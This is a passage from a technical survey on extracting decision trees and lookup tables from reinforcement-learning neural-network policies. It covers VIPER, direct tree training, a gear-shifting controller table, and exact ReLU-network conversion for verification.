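| Moves before the episode ends | 10 | 10 |
| Moves that differ from the expert's | 1 | 9 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

"Always left" copies the expert perfectly until it walks past the prize. "Always right" is wrong nearly all the way and earns almost the maximum. (The proof in the paper puts the disagreement rates at 1/30 and 29/30, as if both walks lasted all 30 steps. They end after ten moves, but the ranking is the same.)

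The formula for lost return ranks the two policies correctly. The single mistake of "always left" loses 30. The first eight mistakes of "always right" lose nothing, because the expert could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time, and the ninth loses 0.5.

VIPER's weight is cruder than the formula, and it wouldn't help in this example. A third action, "down", ends the episode with no points at every position except −8. Choosing the worst action therefore loses all 30 points at every position from −8 to 8, so these positions all get the same weight, and "always left" still looks like the better copy. This happens because the weight depends only on the worst action. If there were only two actions, the worst action would be the only wrong one, and the weight would equal the loss from a mistake.

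Li and colleagues avoid this by giving every action in every state its own cost, equal to the return lost by taking that action instead of the network's choice. They modify CART to use these costs when choosing its tests. On Pong, their tree did about as well as standard VIPER even though it trained only on states that the network had visited, so running the tree to collect training states isn't always essential if the costs are precise enough. They found that using the costs alone needs larger trees, so for small trees they add a penalty for disagreeing with the network.

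### How large the trees were

VIPER's best-known result is on Atari Pong. The source network played from the screen image, while the tree received the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The paper calls this state seven-dimensional but lists eight quantities. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score.

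| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A VIPER tree with 127 nodes came within one point of perfect play, and gaining the last point took another 642 nodes.

The other trees in the 2018 paper vary widely in size. For a version of cart-pole in which the cart must move right while keeping the pole up, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) earned the full 200 points, which reflects how easy cart-pole is more than how well the algorithm works. A simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, needed 31 nodes for a perfect score. A later section covers the attempt to prove that this tree never loses. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous actions, the tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

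These results date from 2018, and later work has not always reproduced the tenfold advantage over DAgger. Kohler and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of equal size did about equally well. They offer three possible reasons: their source network's Q-values may have been poor, their trees allowed slanted splits, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also found little difference between VIPER and a simpler DAgger-style method for small trees. The weighting takes little extra computation when a good Q-function is available, but it can't be relied on to produce a much smaller tree. Other extraction methods have also outperformed VIPER. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement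 Learning* (2025), MoËT, which divides the states among several trees, does better on both fidelity and reward.

### Slanted splits and programs that people can edit

The inputs the tree can test may matter more than the weighting. Kohler and colleagues get their slanted splits by adding the difference between each pair of inputs as a new input, then running ordinary CART on the longer list. The coefficients in these splits can only be 1 and −1, so the cart's rule 2x + v > 0 would still need several tests.

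The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. The symbolic version of the Atari game Seaquest has 172 inputs and therefore 14,706 differences, and for games of this size the fitting ran out of memory. Many of the inputs never change during play, and dropping them left 54 inputs and 1,431 differences.

Each extraction fitted ten trees, adding 10,000 steps of play each time, and took a few minutes. On half-cheetah, trees with a few dozen nodes matched their source network, compared with 9,757 nodes for VIPER. The two source networks were trained with different algorithms, so the comparison is rough.

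Kohler and colleagues give three examples of correcting the resulting Python program by hand:

- **Seaquest:** The player should rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for bringing them to the surface, so neither the network nor the tree did it reliably. One added line, which moves the submarine up whenever it carries a diver, raised the share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.
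- **Pong:** The program partly relied on the opponent's height, which almost always matches the ball's. It failed when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in the code fixed this without any retraining.
- **Tennis:** No single program matched the network. Two programs with 32 nodes each, one for each side of the net, did better together than one program with 64.

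After an edit like the one in Seaquest, the program deliberately differs from the network, so its fidelity no longer measures how good it is. People can also shorten the programs after extraction. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees extracted by the same method and then removes branches. The section on measuring loss discusses how much loss to accept.

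### Optimizing the tree without a teacher

Imitation has a built-in weakness when the tree must be small, because the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best policy overall. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) call this the imitation gap in *SPOT*. An eight-leaf tree trained to copy a complicated network can use up its few tests on details that hardly affect the return. The corridor is an extreme case, since the better of the two simple policies chooses a different action from the expert at nearly every step. The alternative is to search for the tree with the highest return, without a teacher.

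#### Exact search

If the environment has a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, the search for a tree can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. An earlier method, OMDT, puts the whole problem into one such program. Xiong and colleagues break it into rounds. In each round, they hold the current tree's expected returns fixed, score each action in each state, and search for the tree with the highest total score over all states. The scoring then splits into a small calculation for each state, so the search only has to branch over the tests and the leaves' actions.

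One comparison of SPOT with OMDT used nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, and allowed trees of depth three and one hour of computing. SPOT on its own did better on five problems and worse on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, worse on three and the same on one. Some of the differences were large. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64, but in a game where a tiger chases an antelope, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

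SPOT is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy, and in that case the imitation gap isn't a problem. The guarantee doesn't cover the main reason to avoid imitation, which is that the best policy may be too complicated for a small tree.

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs only a simulator that always gives the same result for the same action. It searches the trees up to a given size, with thresholds from a fixed grid, and skips those that can't behave differently from one it has already tried. Suppose a tree tests "s ≥ 1?" and the smallest value of s that passed during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would produce the same run, so the algorithm goes straight to 3. On cart-pole, this reduced the number of trees to try from 2.2 million to 49,000, and the search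 took about a fifth of a second.

The search finds the best tree for the chosen grid and starting states, or establishes that no tree of that size works. But the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of tests. With 40 possible tests and two actions, there are about a million versions of a tree of a given shape with three tests, and about 40 trillion with seven. In the cart-pole experiments, going from three tests to six raised the average time from 0.1 to 40 seconds.

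#### Training with gradients

Larger problems call for something closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. This is hard to do with trees because gradient methods improve a policy through tiny adjustments, and a tiny change to a threshold usually doesn't change a tree's decisions.

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) get around this by fitting a new tree each round. They run the current tree for 10,000 steps, calculate how its action probabilities should shift in each visited state to raise the return, and fit a regression tree to the shifted probabilities. The new tree replaces the old one if it improves the training objective. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most likely action.

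SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, adjusts a single tree throughout training. The tree makes hard yes/no decisions when it acts, but SYMPOL calculates the adjustments as if those decisions were smooth. Because the tree used during training is the same kind that people later read, there is no conversion step where something could be lost. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the same approach as part of a wider family of trees trained by gradients.

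Both methods work without a teacher, but they still use a neural network during training. This network, called the critic, estimates the expected return from each state, which makes the adjustments less noisy. The critic is not part of the finished policy, but only the exact searches use no neural network at any stage.

The table compares the returns of extracted and directly trained trees; higher is better. Vos and Verwer extracted trees with VIPER and limited all trees to 16 leaves. Marton and colleagues extracted trees of depth eight with a DAgger-style method. The last column gives the return of the source network in the first three rows and of a network trained with PPO in the others.

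| Task | Study | Extracted tree | Directly trained tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Vos and Verwer | 367 | 494 | 306 |
| Cart-pole, swinging the pole up first | Vos and Verwer | 444 | 414 | 599 |
| Pendulum, two actions | Vos and Verwer | −207 | −628 | −154 |
| Cart-pole | Marton and colleagues | 476 | 500 | 500 |
| Pendulum, continuous actions | Marton and colleagues | −854 | −323 | −191 |
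| Mountain car, continuous actions | Marton and colleagues | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| Lunar lander | Marton and colleagues | −150 | −57 | 241 |

Neither extracting a tree from a network nor training one without a teacher is consistently better. The two studies reach opposite results on the pendulum, though their actions, tree sizes and algorithms all differ. On cart-pole, Vos and Verwer's source network performed poorly. The tree extracted from it did better, but still did much worse than the tree trained without a teacher. In Marton and colleagues' paper, "no information loss" means only that the tree performs as well after training as it did during training. On lunar lander, the tree still scores almost 300 points less than the network.

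### When the network is needed

If the tree is meant to describe a network that will stay in use, it has to be trained to imitate that network. A tree trained directly on the reward may play the same game well, but people can't use it to learn what the network does.

If the tree will replace the network, the network is useful only for finding the tree. An exact search for a small tree needs no trained network, and it is worth trying first when there is a known model of a few thousand states or a fast deterministic simulator with a handful of variables. If a search by Demirović and colleagues' method fails, it rules out every tree on the grid. With an ordinary simulator, training a small tree directly is quick enough to try alongside extraction. SYMPOL took less than 30 seconds on average for a million steps.

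Extracting a tree from a network makes the most sense when a good network already exists or when the tree has to be large. SPOT's trees had at most eight leaves in these experiments and Vos and Verwer's at most 16, while SYMPOL's averaged about 50 nodes. VIPER's perfect Pong player had 769 nodes and its half-cheetah controller nearly 10,000, far more than the direct methods have produced. Extraction can reach these sizes because the network has already learned what to do, which is the hard part. CART then only has to fit labelled examples, which it can do quickly for trees of almost any size.

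## From tree to lookup table: a gear-shifting controller

In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to choose gears in a car with an automatic transmission. They extracted a small tree from one of the networks and rewrote it as a lookup table with 30 entries. The researchers came from Fraunhofer Austria, Bosch and partner institutes in Austria and Hungary.

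### Why the engineers wanted a table

Carmakers develop safety-related software under ISO 26262, an international standard whose sixth part covers software development from the safety requirements to the final tests (ISO, 2018). Laflamme and colleagues avoid putting a neural network in the car because the standard doesn't account for machine learning. At one point they write that the regulations prohibit neural network policies. That claim seems too strong, since Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, say only that ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks.

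The rules are also changing. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a separate specification for AI safety in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover the details of particular methods such as deep networks. A new edition of the software part of ISO 26262 is at the working-draft stage, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

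Even if the standards come to accept networks, tables have practical advantages. They need very little computing power, and control engineers already use them everywhere and know how to review them. A tree written as nested if-statements would keep the network out of the car just as well, but would be less familiar to the people who have to approve it.

### Training the network

The car exists only in a simulation made by MathWorks. A simulated driver works the pedals to follow a prescribed speed curve, and the controller chooses the gear. The benchmark is the simulation's own shift map, which MathWorks had already tuned for fuel economy. In MathWorks' *Optimize Transmission Control Module Shift Schedules*, such tuning raises fuel economy from about 38 to 40 miles per gallon in the current version of the simulation. Laflamme and colleagues used a modified version, so their figures aren't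 directly comparable.

The network receives the vehicle speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal (from 0 to 1). It chooses a gear every half second and receives this reward:

reward = −α × |target speed − actual speed| − fuel used since the last decision

The factor α sets how much following the speed curve matters compared with saving fuel. Laflamme and colleagues varied it between 0.1 and 1 and trained the networks with PPO on FTP-75, a standard American driving cycle. Many policies earned similar rewards, some by saving more fuel and others by following the curve more closely, so the researchers kept 34 networks.

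The finished policies were judged by fuel economy and speed faults. A fault occurs when the car spends more than a second outside a tolerance band around the target speed. The official test procedure allows ten faults per cycle.

The researchers had first tried to skip the network and learn a table directly with Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of Q(s, a) for every cell and every action. According to Laflamme (2024), in *Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides on the same study, this never produced a policy better than the benchmark. Each entry must converge separately, so the table needs more training data than a network does. With 100 intervals per input and nine possible actions, there would be nine million entries. A coarser table has fewer, but someone must choose the boundaries between its cells before knowing where the policy should change gear. The entries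 for any cell that training never reaches contain nothing useful. Starting from a trained network avoids the boundary problem, because the tree can place boundaries where the network's choices change.

### From network to table

The conversion has five steps:

1. Take 100 evenly spaced values of each input and form every combination, which gives 100³ = 1,000,000 states.
2. Record the gear that the network picks in each state.
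3. Fit decision trees to these examples with standard software, fixing the depth of each tree in advance.
4. Choose a tree and list the thresholds that it uses for each input.
5. Cut the range of each input at its thresholds, and fill every resulting cell with the gear that the tree gives there.

Unlike DAgger and VIPER, this procedure never runs the tree to see which states it visits. The policy has only three inputs, so the researchers could sample the whole state space, and they wanted to avoid fitting the tree too closely to the training drives. However, the tree gives states that hardly ever occur, such as high speed with the engine barely turning, the same weight as common ones. The network has had little or no training in those states, so its choices there may be poor examples to copy.

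Laflamme and colleagues print the table for a tree of depth 3, which has seven tests and eight leaves. Only one such tree fits the printed thresholds and gears:

```
vehicle speed <= 39.54 km/h?
  yes: engine speed <= 2091 rpm?
         yes: vehicle speed <= 20.45 km/h?
                yes: gear 2
                no:  gear 6
         no:  engine speed <= 3545 rpm?
                yes: gear 3
                no:  gear 3
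  no:  pedal <= 0.5?
         yes: engine speed <= 3667 rpm?
                yes: gear 8
                no:  gear 5
         no:  engine speed <= 3485 rpm?
                yes: gear 6
                no:  gear 4
```

The tree has two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal. N thresholds cut a range into N + 1 intervals, and each cell of the table combines one interval from every input. For M inputs, the size of the table is therefore:

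cells = (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × … × (N_M + 1)

Here that gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30. In the full table, V is the vehicle speed in km/h:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Pedal ≤ 0.5, V ≤ 20.45 | Pedal ≤ 0.5, V 20.45–39.54 | Pedal ≤ 0.5, V > 39.54 | Pedal > 0.5, V ≤ 20.45 | Pedal > 0.5, V 20.45–39.54 | Pedal > 0.5, V > 39.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2091 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2091–3485 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
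| 3485–3545 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3545–3667 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Above 3667 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The table reproduces the tree exactly. The tree's thresholds lie only on cell boundaries, so all states in a cell get the same result on every test and reach the same leaf. Any loss of performance therefore comes from fitting the tree to the network.

The table repeats itself, though. Gear 3 fills 16 of the 30 cells, because a threshold that matters in one branch of the tree divides the whole table. The test at 3545 rpm has no effect, since both of its leaves give gear 3. Removing it would merge two identical rows and leave 24 cells.

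### How quickly the table grows

A deeper tree can follow the network more closely, but its lookup table may be far larger. The table below shows the largest possible sizes for three inputs. The limit is one million cells because 100 sampled values per input allow at most 99 thresholds, which divide each input into 100 intervals.

| Depth of the tree | Most leaves | Most cells in the lookup table |
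|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 36 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,452 |
| 6 | 64 | 10,648 |
| 9 | 512 | 1,000,000 |

Actual tables can be much smaller, because several tests may share a threshold or most tests may concern a single input. Adding inputs enlarges the table more than adding depth does. Ten inputs with four thresholds each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells, although a tree with 41 leaves can contain all 40 thresholds.

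### What the small table kept

On the training cycle, the network, the tree and the benchmark performed as follows:

| Policy | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Benchmark shift map | 38.76 | 8 |

The network gets 7.74 more miles per gallon than the benchmark, while the tree gets 2.12 more, so the tree keeps only about 27% of the gain. Its fuel economy is still 88% of the network's because the benchmark already reaches 83%. However, the tree follows the speed curve without any faults.

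This tree is also a favourable example, because Laflamme and colleagues chose it as the smallest that beat the benchmark on this cycle. Across all 34 networks, shallow trees varied widely. Some did as well as their networks or better, but trees matched their networks reliably only from a depth of about 9. The plot of these results leaves out trees with more than ten faults, since a car that fails to keep up with the speed curve can have misleadingly good fuel economy. It therefore doesn't show how often shallow trees failed the speed test.

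The researchers then tried the policies on ten other standard driving cycles without further training. One of these, a city cycle, is part of the training cycle, so it isn't really an independent test. Trees of depth 3 generally used more fuel than the networks, and their results varied more. Trees of depth 6 behaved much like the networks. Both the networks and the trees did worst on two cycles with a lot of high-speed driving, which differ most from the training cycle. According to Laflamme's slides, the smallest tree to beat the benchmark on both measures in every cycle had a depth of 5. An engineer who wanted a tree that met this standard might have to review several hundred cells instead of 30.

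All these tests took place in simulation. In the last one, the researchers put the 30-cell table into the original MathWorks model, which looks up a gear every 2 milliseconds instead of every half second. They leave tests in real cars to future work.

The reward also left out comfort and wear. Both the network and the tree change gear much more often than the benchmark. This is partly how they save fuel, but passengers might not accept it. Laflamme and colleagues suggest limiting the number of shifts in a given period. The current table couldn't enforce this limit by itself, because none of its three inputs records when the car last changed gear.

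### Gear 5 at high speed

One entry in the table looks wrong. Above 39.54 km/h, with the pedal no more than halfway down, the table gives gear 8 for engine speeds up to 3667 rpm and gear 5 above that. If the car is in gear 8 when it crosses that threshold, the downshift speeds up an engine that is already turning fast, although the driver isn't asking for much power. This happened during the training cycle, at a moment when both the network and the benchmark stayed in gear 8.

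Laflamme and colleagues attribute the downshift to the tree's small depth. Here, reading the table exposed a mistake that the conversion had introduced, whereas Kohler and colleagues' edit to the Seaquest program corrected a fault that the network also had.

An engineer can correct the entry by changing the 5 to an 8. The effect is easy to predict, because the row and column headings show which states will change. The correction would also make the threshold at 3667 rpm unnecessary, and without the two redundant thresholds the table would have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. Laflamme and colleagues suggest making the change and checking whether it improves the policy, but don't report testing the corrected table.

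### Tuning a table that already exists

Reinforcement learning can produce a good table directly, even though the attempt with Q-learning failed. In *Development of an Artificial Calibrator for Shift Program Optimization*, Kengne Dzegou, Schober and colleagues (2025) used it to adjust the shift maps of a simulated hybrid car with seven gears. Starting from a map typical of a production car, they cut fuel consumption by nearly 5% over a full test cycle. The 30-cell table used about 5% less fuel than its own benchmark, but the cars, cycles and starting maps differ too much to compare the two results. Adjusting a map that already works is easier than filling an empty one, and the result is already a table, so it needs no conversion.

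In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. Their map sets how much air a diesel engine should take in, depending on engine speed and the amount of fuel injected. A network learns a small correction to the map's output. After training, they evaluate the network at each grid point of the map and add the correction to the stored value. The map keeps its size and layout, so they need no tree to find thresholds. Because each correction is small, they repeat the process five times.

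Kampmeier and colleagues tested the result on a real engine control unit connected to a simulated engine. Starting from a deliberately poor map, the method reached about the same overall performance as the production version, with lower nitrogen oxide emissions but slightly more soot. They acknowledge that reading the network only at the grid points loses some precision. However, the map kept nearly the same values for conditions that training rarely or never reached.

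## Converting a network exactly

The 30-cell gear table lost most of the network's fuel savings because the tree behind it was too small to match the network's decisions. Other conversions reproduce the network exactly. Anything proved about an exact copy also holds for the network on the inputs that the conversion covers, which is useful for verification. An exact copy helps a human reader much less, because an exact tree can be as hard to understand as the network.

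### Storing the answer for every state

If a policy has a finite number of possible inputs, one can run the network once on each and store the action. The 25-state cart policy would need 25 runs. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the architecture doesn't matter.

Sensor readings usually vary continuously, but rounding them makes the set of possible inputs finite. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a rounding step in front of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The grid has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and four for each speed, which gives 860,672 combinations. A network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons processed all of them in 0.87 seconds on one processor core.

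The rounding itself changes the policy. At x = 0.4 and v = 0, the cart formula from the first section gives a push to the left, but rounding changes x to 0, and the formula then gives a push to the right. A region narrower than the grid spacing can disappear. But the six-leaf tree's thresholds lie halfway between grid points, so the tree now matches the rounded policy everywhere except possibly at those midpoints.

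The stored answers therefore describe the network with its rounding step, so the network has to run with that step. One standard safety requirement covers only 60 of the grid points, and Jia and Rinard evaluated them in 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a tool that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds, but it also had to cover every value between the grid points. Rounding was reasonable because the networks had learned from a table with the same grid, and earlier simulations had shown that using the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively.

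Enumeration also accounts for rounding errors, because it can use the same software that will run in the aircraft. Many verification tools treat a network's calculations as exact, so their results can be wrong for that software.

The number of inputs limits which networks can be tabulated. At a million evaluations per second, filling a grid with 100 values per input takes one second for three inputs, 12 days for six and about 300 years for eight.

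### A ReLU network as a tree

Without rounding, we can't list all the inputs, but for a ReLU network we can list regions of inputs instead. A hidden neuron is on if its weighted sum is positive and off if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network computes only weighted sums of weighted sums, which simplify to a single weighted sum of the inputs.

For example, suppose the cart's position x and velocity v can be any numbers from −2 to 2, and a network with two hidden neurons controls it:

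neuron 1 = max(0, 2x + v)

neuron 2 = max(0, x − 1)

score = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1

The cart pushes left if the score is above 0 and right otherwise. There are four on/off patterns:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Region | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2x + v ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 | −1 | Right |
| On | Off | 2x + v > 0 and x ≤ 1 | 2x + v − 1 | Left if 2x + v > 1 |
| On | On | 2x + v > 0 and x > 1 | 3x + v − 2 | Left if 3x + v > 2 |
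| Off | On | 2x + v ≤ 0 and x > 1 | x − 2 | Left if x > 2 |

The last pattern never occurs in the permitted range. If x is above 1 and 2x + v is at most 0, then v must be below −2. The other three regions give this tree:

```
2x + v > 0?
  no:  push right
  yes: x > 1?
         no:  2x + v > 1?
                yes: push left
                no:  push right
         yes: 3x + v > 2?
                yes: push left
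                no:  push right
```

It gives the same action as the network for every x and v from −2 to 2, with no grid.

In a deeper network, the inputs to a second-layer neuron depend on which first-layer neurons are on. The neuron's test is still a weighted sum of x and v, but the weights differ from branch to branch. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) describes an algorithm for calculating these weights. It adds one neuron at a time, keeping that neuron's weights in the "on" branch and replacing them with zeros in the "off" branch. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, though finding and storing all the regions is difficult.

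Some controllers that aren't networks have the same structure. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) converts controllers that solve an optimization problem at every step into trees. The trees are exact for simpler problems but only approximate controllers with many regions.

### How many regions there are

Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns. With 30 neurons, that is more than a billion. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) builds the tree by testing the neurons one after another, and the tree grows exponentially with the size of the network.

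Most of these patterns are impossible when the network has few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the kth line adds at most k regions. A layer of n neurons therefore creates at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2 regions, or 466 for 30 neurons. With four inputs, the limit for 30 neurons is 31,931. All 2³⁰ patterns can occur only if the network has 30 or more inputs.

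Further layers divide these regions again, but a neuron splits only the regions that its boundary crosses. The number of pieces along any straight line through the input space is at most the product of (layer width + 1) over all layers. For three layers of ten neurons, this limit is 11³ = 1,331 pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses the limit to check its counts.

A network can have far fewer regions than the limits allow. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, generated random networks with seven inputs and five hidden layers of seven neurons. One had 638 regions, although its 35 neurons allow 34 billion patterns. Trained networks may have more or fewer regions than random ones.

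### Leaving out impossible branches

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid creating impossible branches in the first place:

1. Start with one region that contains all inputs.
2. Look for a neuron that can be both on and off within the region, beginning with the earliest layer. If there is one, split the region at that neuron's boundary and repeat this step for both parts.
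3. If no such neuron remains, check whether more than one action can have the highest score. If so, split the region between two of these actions and repeat.
4. Otherwise, make the region a leaf with its one possible action.

Each check determines whether any input satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming can do efficiently. In the cart example, no permitted input has both 2x + v ≤ 0 and x > 1, so the algorithm doesn't test neuron 2 in that branch. The tree has five leaves, compared with eight if every path tested both neurons and the score.

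For a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the tree's size grows at most polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The exponent in this bound is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so with two hidden layers, doubling that width multiplies the bound by 16 for a policy with two inputs and by 256 for one with four.

#### Faster proofs on two small tasks

Chang and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole and on mountain car, in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill. Every conversion took less than a minute. Working one or two time steps at a time, they then calculated a box containing every state the system could have reached. Using the tree instead of the network made this calculation up to 21 times faster for 200 steps of mountain car and up to twice as fast for 25 steps of cart-pole. A network gives the solver an extra variable and an either-or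 choice for every neuron, while each test in the tree is one weighted sum of the original inputs.

These are small problems, with two inputs for mountain car and four for cart-pole. The networks included one with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for mountain car and some with one or two hidden layers of eight neurons for cart-pole. When the researchers put all the time steps into a single problem, which avoids the errors that build up from box to box, even tiny controllers became too hard to solve. The solver needed more than 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours) beyond 38 steps for a mountain car network with one hidden neuron, and beyond 64 steps for the equivalent three-leaf tree. On cart-pole, the solver failed for every controller beyond ten steps.

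Chang and colleagues also used their own solver and left a fuller comparison with leading verification tools to future work. Their results show that a tree can be easier to verify than the same policy written as a network, but they don't show that this advantage holds with dozens of inputs. The advantage was already much smaller on cart-pole than on mountain car, which has fewer inputs, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

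In this approach, the network still controls the system and the tree is used only for the proof. The tree would have been a poor replacement for the network, since trees converted from deeper networks took longer to choose an action.

### Exact but unreadable

The two-neuron cart network has nine numbers, counting zeros. Its tree has four tests, each with two weights and a threshold, for a total of 12 numbers, so the tree is no simpler even for this small network. In the tree for a larger network, the same neuron appears in many branches with different weights, and the tree can become far larger than the network.

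Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, limit the tree's size by building only the branches that a data set uses. Extrapolating from smaller networks, they estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need 31 to 630 GB of memory. The 2020 algorithm would need more than 10²³ GB. They still consider the trees too complex to understand, so they summarise them by calculating how much each input contributes to the output.

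Their trees are exact only on the data used to build them. A new input may need a branch that the tree lacks, and adding it requires the original network. This matters more for controlling a system, where a policy's own actions can lead it to new states, than for explaining past decisions. It also rules out proofs about all inputs, and such proofs are the main reason to want an exact tree.

Preto and Finger translate each neuron into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values can be any number from 0 to 1, and add formulas that link the neurons together. This avoids listing regions, and the result grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Converting a network with 500 neurons took less than five seconds on average. But deciding whether such formulas can all be true together is NP-complete, so the main difficulty is in answering questions about the representation rather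 than building it. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas may also be hard for people to interpret.

Someone who wants to understand a policy will therefore usually learn more from a small approximate tree, as long as they know how often and where it is wrong.

### Binarised networks as decision diagrams

A binarised network uses only two values, such as −1 and 1, for its weights and for the signals between neurons. If its inputs are also yes/no values, the number of possible inputs is finite but may be far too large to list. For example, a black-and-white image with 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A decision diagram can sometimes represent the network exactly without listing every input.

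This works because each neuron only checks whether at least k of its n signals have the value that its weights favour. A diagram can test the signals in order and merge all branches that have reached the same count. For "at least 51 of 101", it needs 51 × 51 = 2,601 tests, while any axis-aligned tree needs more than 10²⁹ leaves. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses these counting rules to turn blocks of a network into diagrams. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles individual neurons with an algorithm whose running time depends on the number and size of the weights.

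Combining the neurons is harder, because the diagram for a whole network can be much larger than the diagrams for its parts. In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi instead used a learning algorithm to construct a diagram of the network's behaviour in a chosen region of inputs. According to *QVIP* (2022), that method has limited scalability. Shi and colleagues obtained compact results with sentential decision diagrams, a more general form in which one test can involve several variables.

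Once the diagram exists, researchers can use it to answer counting questions that would be intractable on the network. Shi and colleagues used diagrams this way to measure robustness, meaning how much an input can change before the output does. They found that two networks trained on the same handwritten digits were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness.

These networks classify images and don't control anything. *QVIP* also notes that diagram methods hardly extend to networks that use several bits per number. As with rounded inputs, the conversion is exact only for the simplified network, since reducing an ordinary network's weights to one bit changes the policy before it is compiled.

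### Choosing the form before training

When conversion comes after training, nobody controls how many regions the network ends up with. The alternative is to choose a convenient form first and train the policy within it, as SYMPOL does with axis-aligned trees. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, use a grid with one linear formula per cell:

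1. Divide the state space into equal cells.
2. Give the network only the boundaries of the current cell, and have it output the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ.
3. Use the actual state to calculate the action as b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.
4. Train the network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Run the trained network once for each cell and store the coefficients.

The network's coefficients are the same for every state in a cell, so storing one formula per cell reproduces the policy exactly. In an example with two state variables and four cells, the formula is roughly −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂ when both variables are negative and −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂ when both are positive. The formulas are similar enough to show that the policy is almost a single linear rule.

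Tian and colleagues chose the grid by starting with one cell and adding more until the policy reached a required reward. Cart-pole needed 16 cells, compared with 254 when each cell had a constant action. A simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needed one cell instead of 412. Its state has 12 variables and its controller sets three actions, so the whole policy is three formulas with 13 coefficients each, or 39 numbers. The rewards were comparable to those of ordinary networks, and training took slightly longer.

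After training, the verifier handles only the formulas, so the network's size hardly affects verification time. On one benchmark, verification took about 3.3 seconds whether the network had three layers of 100 neurons or four layers of 200. Verisig 2.0, a tool for ordinary networks, needed 1,443 seconds for a network of the larger size, 438 times as long. Another tool, Polar, took 1.4 to 55 times as long in the cases it could verify. For the quadrotor, Tian and colleagues calculated the reachable states for 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other tools had completed only two steps after two hours.

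However, the tools were verifying different policies, because the grid policy and the ordinary network were trained separately. Someone who must verify an existing network therefore can't get the speed-up, which requires control over how the policy is trained. The grid can also become too large, since cutting each of the quadrotor's 12 variables in half would produce 4,096 cells, and cutting each into ten would produce a trillion.

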